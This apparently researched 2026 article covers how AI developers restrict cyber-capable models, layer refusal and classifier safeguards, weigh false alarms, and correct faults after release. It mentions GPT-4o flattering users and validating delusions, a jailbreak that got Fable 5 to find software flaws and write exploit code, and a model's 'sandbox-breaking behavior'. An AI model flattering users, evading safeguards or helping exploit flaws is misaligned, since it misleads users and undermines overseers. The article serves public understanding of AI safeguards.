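Sam Altman criticised Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview as marketing based on fear. Calling a product too dangerous to sell does get attention, and the customers who are let in may feel privileged. But Anthropic had evidence that the danger was real, because the UK's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

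OpenAI also restricted access to its models' cyber abilities. On 7 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). In September, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government. Its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that those abilities could make attackers more effective without suitable safeguards. Anthropic had given much the same reason in April.

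Altman's criticism is more convincing when applied to how broad Anthropic's restriction was. OpenAI generally sold the main model to everyone and held back the hacking abilities. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview for two months, so people who wanted it for medicine or ordinary programming went without it too. Since June, the companies' approaches have been much more similar. Both companies also have a commercial interest in selling to defenders, and Forlini reports that OpenAI considers those sales a critical source of revenue.

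### Whether defenders get enough time

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model:

time to confirm + time to patch + time to install < defenders' lead

Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose that confirming the flaw takes another four weeks and that users need six weeks to install the patch, or 12 weeks in total. If defenders got the model 26 weeks before attackers, they would have time to deal with any flaw they found in the first 14 weeks, but if they got it only eight weeks before, every flaw would still be open on some users' computers when attackers got the model.

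This calculation leaves out the time flaws spend in a queue before anyone starts work on them. If maintainers could together fix 300 serious flaws a month (an invented figure), the estimated 3,900 would take 13 months. More organisations looking for flaws would make the queue longer unless they also helped with repairs. Anthropic has recognised this and plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

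It is uncertain how long defenders will keep their lead over attackers. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had roughly matched Mythos after one month, but it also vetted its users, so attackers did not get unrestricted access. The lead ends when attackers can get a comparable model without working safeguards, most likely one with open weights.

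In July, open models were still well behind leading US models in cyberattack ability. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long tasks than earlier open-weight models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on one of Irregular's tests.

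By November the gap between open and restricted models was small on at least some tasks. The testing company Vals had models follow multi-step instructions for attacking simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open model from DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 in computing with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks the low price will attract defenders as well as attackers to open models, and that limits on closed models may work less well than their developers hoped.

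But devising an attack is harder than following instructions, and closed models have kept getting better at it. In the hardened network test that both Astra versions passed, AISI gave the models a goal but no plan for reaching it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders were watching the network. Each advance like this can give vetted defenders a new head start, but they begin it with flaws from the previous one still unfixed.

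### Who is left out

Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, which got help with their security while smaller firms waited. The best defence of this choice is that a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

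But many organisations also run their own software that no large supplier will repair. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but by June it had invited about 200 organisations. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to Daybreak. Local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for access, training and technical help, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*. Smaller companies can also benefit through approved security firms such as Accenture or Cloudflare, without running the models themselves.

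Requiring approval in advance works poorly in emergencies, because a firm that has never needed special access may not think of applying until an attack has begun. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help with its defence. They refused, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Most countries had no organisation in the June expansion. Anthropic says it intends to reach many more, but it has reason to be careful because each new partner is another place from which somebody could steal access. A hospital in an excluded country still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use the model to check its own systems. Any future access may also depend on the US government, since Anthropic needed its approval to restore Mythos 5 even for American organisations.

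Independent researchers face a similar problem. They can apply for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI reserves Red for organisations, with a few exceptions. Organisations are easier to identify and hold to a contract, which is a fair reason to start with them. OpenAI has also given an earlier cyber model to AISI and CAISI for testing, and Anthropic lifts some safeguards on its public models for verified security professionals. Still, anyone who doubts a company's claims about its restricted model usually has to rely on testers the company chose.

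### When a developer can't limit access

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls, but it can still decide what the model learns before publication.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot released the model through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

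Removing material from the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the earlier model's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive work. Anyone with the weights can also train refusals away, but they would have to teach the model a skill it never learned.

Moonshot measured the effect using a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the predecessor's score.

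| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyber material removed | 81.0% |
| Similar version without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it erased only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57.5-percentage-point gain over the predecessor. One likely reason is that a model good at understanding and changing complicated software is also good at finding weaknesses in that software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to this general skill. A developer that wanted to remove much more of the danger might have to make the model a worse programmer.

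Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a lenient test of marginal risk because it compares an open model with the most capable hacking models, which are closed and whose developers reserve the strongest abilities for vetted users. An open model could be weaker than all of them and still be far better than anything most criminals can get.

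Publishing the weights also benefits defenders. Moonshot argues that more organisations can then inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, without anyone's approval. But Moonshot's licence lets users retrain the model, so they could try to restore what the company removed. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two licence conditions, which apply to large businesses. These businesses may have to sign an agreement with Moonshot or display the model's name.

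## Safeguards on public models and what they cost users

Most customers use the public version of a model and never apply for special access, so the developer knows little about any of them but still has to stop the few who would misuse the model. Developers use several safeguards in a row because one may catch what another misses. Each safeguard also hinders some people who mean no harm.

### The layers a request passes through

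The first layer is training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, which needs no extra system. These refusals fail when somebody finds a wording that gets past them. A model that refuses too readily also turns away harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Anthropic found very little over-refusal in the model underneath Fable 5 when it tested ordinary sensitive topics, so the complaints about Fable 5 were mainly about its classifiers.

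Classifiers are the second layer, and they check both a model's inputs and its outputs. On Astra, a fast classifier first picks out messages that concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model, which OpenAI trained to apply its safety rules, then judges how dangerous the answer would be and can block it. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it works. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system holds back the answer until another check clears or blocks it.

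For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose each layer misses one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful request in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, one in ten does. Classifiers can also miss a harmful project that someone splits across several conversations that each look innocent.

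Checks on the account can catch some of these projects. When an account collects enough warnings, OpenAI may review it more closely, use stricter refusals, suggest that its owner apply for trusted access, or ban it. Thousands of people may reach a model through one company's app, so OpenAI lets the company attach an identifier to each user. OpenAI can then act against one person instead of the whole app. But account checks work poorly against somebody who keeps opening new accounts or has taken over a trusted one.

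In the final layer, later review, the developer searches stored traffic for patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as one group working through many accounts. This can reveal an attack that every earlier check missed, but only after the model has helped with it, and only if the developer has kept the data.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Classifiers were the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at their launch on 9 June 2026. The classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation attempts, to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic notified users each time.

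An answer from a slightly weaker model is much better than none, but the switch can be confusing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A web page can therefore cause a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious. If the user then goes back to Fable, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again.

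A blocked API request ends without an answer unless the software's developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and only in areas where it thinks false alarms are rarest, such as biology.

The evidence that the classifiers worked was good for a new system. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock help with a wide range of harmful tasks. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic wanted jailbreaks to be so slow and costly that it could detect one before many people used it,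 but didn't expect to stop every attacker.

That plan requires a record of what people did, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. A bank or hospital that doesn't let suppliers store its data could be unable to use the models even if its requests never triggered a classifier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, warned that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts".

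Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged in June. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told the security magazine CSO that Fable 5 handed off his routine tasks, including incident response and basic forensics, which are defensive work. Biologists fared worse, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months.

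In independent testing, the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Opus 4.8 is also a strong model, so a drop that large probably means many blocked questions got no answer at all.

Fallback did better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of more practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the share Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions. People who use a model for demanding technical work may trigger its safeguards much more often than the average user.

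### How the safeguards changed up to Fable 5.2

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July after the government suspension, it added a hardened classifier that flagged more routine coding by mistake, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Later updates made these false alarms less common.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Hardened cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding |
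| 7 August | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | More precise cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, which may also look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| 9 November | New safeguards in Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

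Biology is hard to filter because useful and harmful research can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from toxic parts of snake venom. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts for comments. Anthropic then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests.

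After that, people could usually ask Fable about their lab results or their biology homework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, though by then it was the newer Opus 5. The 85% reduction therefore helped patients and students much more than it helped drug designers.

The September figure for cybersecurity, a 60% reduction, comes partly from a more precise classifier and partly from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for flaws in software, which the company had previously meant to block. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests to write attack code or test a system by breaking into it still go to an Opus model. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic kept a wide margin for error, and the model's safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

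By then, the friction was affecting Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

The November figures come from early testing, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the successive reductions compound, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6), and cybersecurity blocks to about 16% of their August level (0.4 × 0.4). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different sets of products.

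Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rules. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable with no data retention while Anthropic built a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Automated monitoring runs on the data there, and by default the customer does any human review. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the companies trying the system in November. Customers who weren't eligible still had 30-day retention.

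Protection against copying became stricter over the same months. Anthropic stopped letting developers edit Claude's earlier context while keeping its reasoning, which is a known way to extract that reasoning to train another model. The company expected the change to affect integrations that a small number of customers had built, but it reports that the anti-copying techniques in Fable 5.2 reduced the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99%.

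### Refusals and interruptions on GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI put extra effort into the model's own refusals. Its published refusal rate of 91.5% comes from a test of these refusals alone, with the classifiers switched off. Other AI models had written the test's jailbreak prompts to get past earlier OpenAI models, which partly explains the lower refusal rate of 59% for one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the earlier models' scores don't represent everyday use. The improvement is probably still real, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

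A refusal rate can also be high because a model refuses too readily, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI suspects that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, reflect a general tendency to refuse. The refusal rate on harmful requests therefore means little without the rate on harmless ones. SecureBio measured both rates in biology, with safeguards in place.

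| Share of requests refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but it also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI's own biology refusal test showed a similar but smaller effect, with wrongful refusals rising from 1.1% to 2.2%. In OpenAI's broader safety tests, though, Astra was both safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

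The monitor that checks for misaligned actions can also interrupt the work of Astra's users. It covers almost all external work in which the model uses tools, at what OpenAI calls a "significant compute cost". In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review what happened and let the work continue. If the monitor stops a conversation through the API, the user can't resume it. Some API requests aren't linked into a single task, so the monitor has no task to pause.

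Two days before the launch, OpenAI warned that its checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". It expected this to affect some long-running tasks and some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If a user leaves Astra working overnight and a false alarm stops it at midnight, no work gets done for the rest of the night.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are very rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier detects 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

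True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the requests the classifier flags are harmful. Catching more harmful requests would hardly change this, because the classifier already catches nearly all of them. To raise the share to half, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

One alarm is therefore a poor reason to ban a user. Repeated alarms on one account are better evidence of misuse, but a virologist who regularly asks about viruses will trigger them too.

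A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but people send many requests in one sitting. If each harmless request has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a session of 50 requests is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. This resembles Fable 5's launch rate only because of the numbers chosen here, but it shows how a classifier that is right about 99.9% of harmless requests can still interrupt one session in 20. An AI agent that makes 1,000 separately checked requests during a long task would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

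In practice, false alarms affect some people much more than others. Suppose that one user in 20 works in biology or security and triggers a classifier in every session, while nobody else ever does. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is again 5%, but the model is nearly useless to those users. Someone who sees only the average can't tell this from a small annoyance that everyone shares.

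### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows three thresholds for one imaginary classifier, again assuming 10 harmful requests in a million.

| Setting | Harmful requests detected | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed per million | Harmless requests blocked per million | Sessions of 50 requests with a false alarm |
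|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 39% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stops, and moving from the middle setting to the strict one blocks about 100,000. If each wrongful block costs a user $1 in lost time and worse help, the strict setting costs users about $100,000 for every additional harmful request it stops. That would be far too much to stop a typical scam email, but it might be cheap for stopping a request that would really help somebody build a biological weapon. A developer therefore has good reason to use different thresholds for different dangers.

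Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. One that gets only slightly past the classifier will unlock requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. An attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to reach anything worse.

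A wide margin makes most sense when a developer doesn't yet know how good its classifier is. Once the developer has seen which harmless requests the classifier blocks in real use, the same margin is harder to justify.

### Reducing both kinds of error

A better classifier can both miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones, because it separates them more clearly. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that one such system added 23% to the computing needed to run a model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. At that rate, about 17% of sessions with 50 requests would include a refusal, if refusals were independent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that resists attacks better, takes much less computing to run and raises fewer false alarms.

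Checking requests in stages can reduce the computing that safeguards need. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a small detector on Claude Opus 5 reads the model's activations on every request and passes only suspicious cases to a second model, which judges both the request and the answer. If a check that adds 23% to the computing ran on only one request in 20, it would add little more than 1%, plus the computing for the first detector. The developer can then use a more careful second check, which can clear many of the first detector's false alarms. But the second check can't catch a harmful request that the first one missed, so the first has to be sensitive.

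Context also helps distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. A question about how a piece of malware spreads is less worrying from a user who has spent the past hour repairing an infected network than from one who has spent it choosing victims. Account history can also help, and Anthropic uses what it calls account trust signals to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5. But attackers can invent a cover story or steal a trusted account, so context should count for less when the possible harm is very large.

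Fallback reduces the user's loss from each false alarm, but not the number of false alarms. If a weaker model's answer cuts that loss from $1 to 10 cents, the strict setting in the example costs $10,000 per additional harmful request stopped instead of $100,000. The developer can then justify a stricter threshold and stop more harmful requests. Fallback also improves whenever the second-best model does, as it did for biology when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8. However, a visible switch to the weaker model shows attackers which requests trigger the classifier. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic gave this as its reason for briefly hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards.

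Some requests remain ambiguous even after careful analysis, and for these, exempting vetted users from some safeguards helps more than a better classifier could. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, small demonstrations that defenders use to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of them under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue's looser settings, although with those settings it still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise invites security and biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos.

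## Correcting or withdrawing a model after release

When a model or its safeguards fail in public, the developer has to notice the fault, judge how serious it is, choose a remedy and check that the remedy works. OpenAI did all of this within a week in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government couldn't agree on how serious a fault was, and two models went offline for almost three weeks.

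### From the first report to a fix

Users are often the first to notice a fault, but they mostly complain about faults they can see and dislike. People who enjoy being flattered and criminals who have found a jailbreak have no reason to complain, so developers also search their own records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says Anthropic uses its stored Fable 5 traffic to find wrongly blocked requests as well as attacks.

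At the end of June 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

The developer must then decide which reports are urgent, which is known as triage. The industry had no agreed way to do this for jailbreaks, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

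- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort a person needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic says it would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed that a jailbreak was among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. Like other measures of marginal risk, capability gain is relative to what widely available models can do, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those models improve.

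The developer also has to test that a fix stops the reported fault and the variations an attacker would try next, and that it doesn't disrupt too much ordinary use.

### Remedies from lightest to heaviest

| Remedy | What the developer does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a classifier | Blocks more requests of one kind | People with similar but harmless requests |
| Close an account | Ends one customer's access | That customer, who may be innocent |
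| Disable a feature | Removes one function for everybody | People who relied on the function |
| Return to an earlier version | Undoes an update | People who benefited from the update |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all use of it | Every user |

A lighter remedy is better if it works, but it has to match the fault. Closing an account does little about a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website, but it works better when the problem is one customer. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos after a request from the US government. Disabling a feature suits a fault in one function, such as the context editing that Anthropic restricted to prevent copying.

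A developer can also use a light remedy to limit the harm while it prepares a heavier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

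According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the faulty update added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

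Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and good scores, and it launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

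The user ratings were a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had based both the model's training and its evaluation partly on users' approval, so flattery could improve both the training reward and the test result. The expert testers were more useful because they asked whether the model behaved as it should, rather than whether people liked it.

OpenAI spent two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. This quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday, OpenAI started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

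OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned early trials for volunteers, and gave expert testers' impressions more weight. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

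OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which suggests that a model's behaviour can now block a launch there, although Astra's faults were different.

The reversal was quick by most standards, and OpenAI could make it because it still had a working earlier version. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the episode. Returning to the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's encouragement.

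### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Two days after Fable 5's public launch in June 2026, the US government learned of a weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws through prompting. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a White House call planned for another subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening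 or the next morning.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 wherever they lived, even if they worked for Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script testing the model about once a minute, and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records that it stopped working at 9:59 pm.

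The government says Anthropic left it no choice. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both sides. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials called the directive a last resort after hours of requests. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the directive if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's recklessness for the loss of trust.

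Officials also thought the model itself justified special treatment. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats in the same way because they did not surpass Mythos's level of ability.

A source close to Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying that the company had told the government several times about the planned launch and nobody had objected. Then, at 1 pm on Friday, the source said, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The two sides disagree about when the pressure began. An official told Axios that talks had already gone on for hours that morning. In both accounts, Anthropic didn't withdraw the models voluntarily.

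Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in question were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model for a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

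Most of the technical evidence published since supports Anthropic. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response did not match what they had found.

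However, Anthropic's comparison shows only that the results in the report were ordinary. Someone with more time might still have used the technique to get something worse. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only that the model had found flaws, and the company didn't describe the demonstration code until 18 days later. Officials had some reason to be nervous, because Anthropic had said in April that a model of this kind was too dangerous for general release. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

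Without a shared standard, Anthropic treated the finding as a minor bug, while the government treated it as a national security threat. The four criteria for scoring jailbreaks would have helped clarify the dispute. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on two of them, capability gain and breadth. The government could then have said which score it disputed.

### What the suspension did to customers

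Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the error message that Willison received recommended Opus 4.8. Switching was a small inconvenience for someone using Fable 5 to edit an essay, but a more serious problem for businesses that had built the model into their software. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that these businesses might face interruptions even if all their staff were American. Before switching, they might also have to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and their industry's regulations.

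The suspension also took a tool away from defenders. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the directive, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Executives Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic*. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that removing the best defences without a good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing. If they were right that attackers had close substitutes, the suspension did little to stop attacks, but defenders would have had the same substitutes and so lost less than the letter suggests.

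A more precise order might have spared many of these users. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the problem partly to the choice of tool, since governments designed export controls for things that cross borders. An online model stays in a data centre while people around the world use it, so a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for Americans as well.

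### How the two models came back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff arrive in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have ended without agreement |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but its users were known and trusted. Fable 5 stayed offline longer because anyone could use it. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, it was still unclear on the day of the partial return what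 Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

Four days later, Anthropic described its fix, a better classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it said, the model might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the government's own specialists did not think the original safeguards were weak, which makes the suspension harder to justify.

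The 99% figure shows that the classifier works against one known technique, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones, so Anthropic also needs the reporting programme and continued testing. The fix brought more false alarms, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of restricted coding tasks and blocked questions about basic biology.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

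1. It will give officials early access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
2. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
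4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary industry standard.

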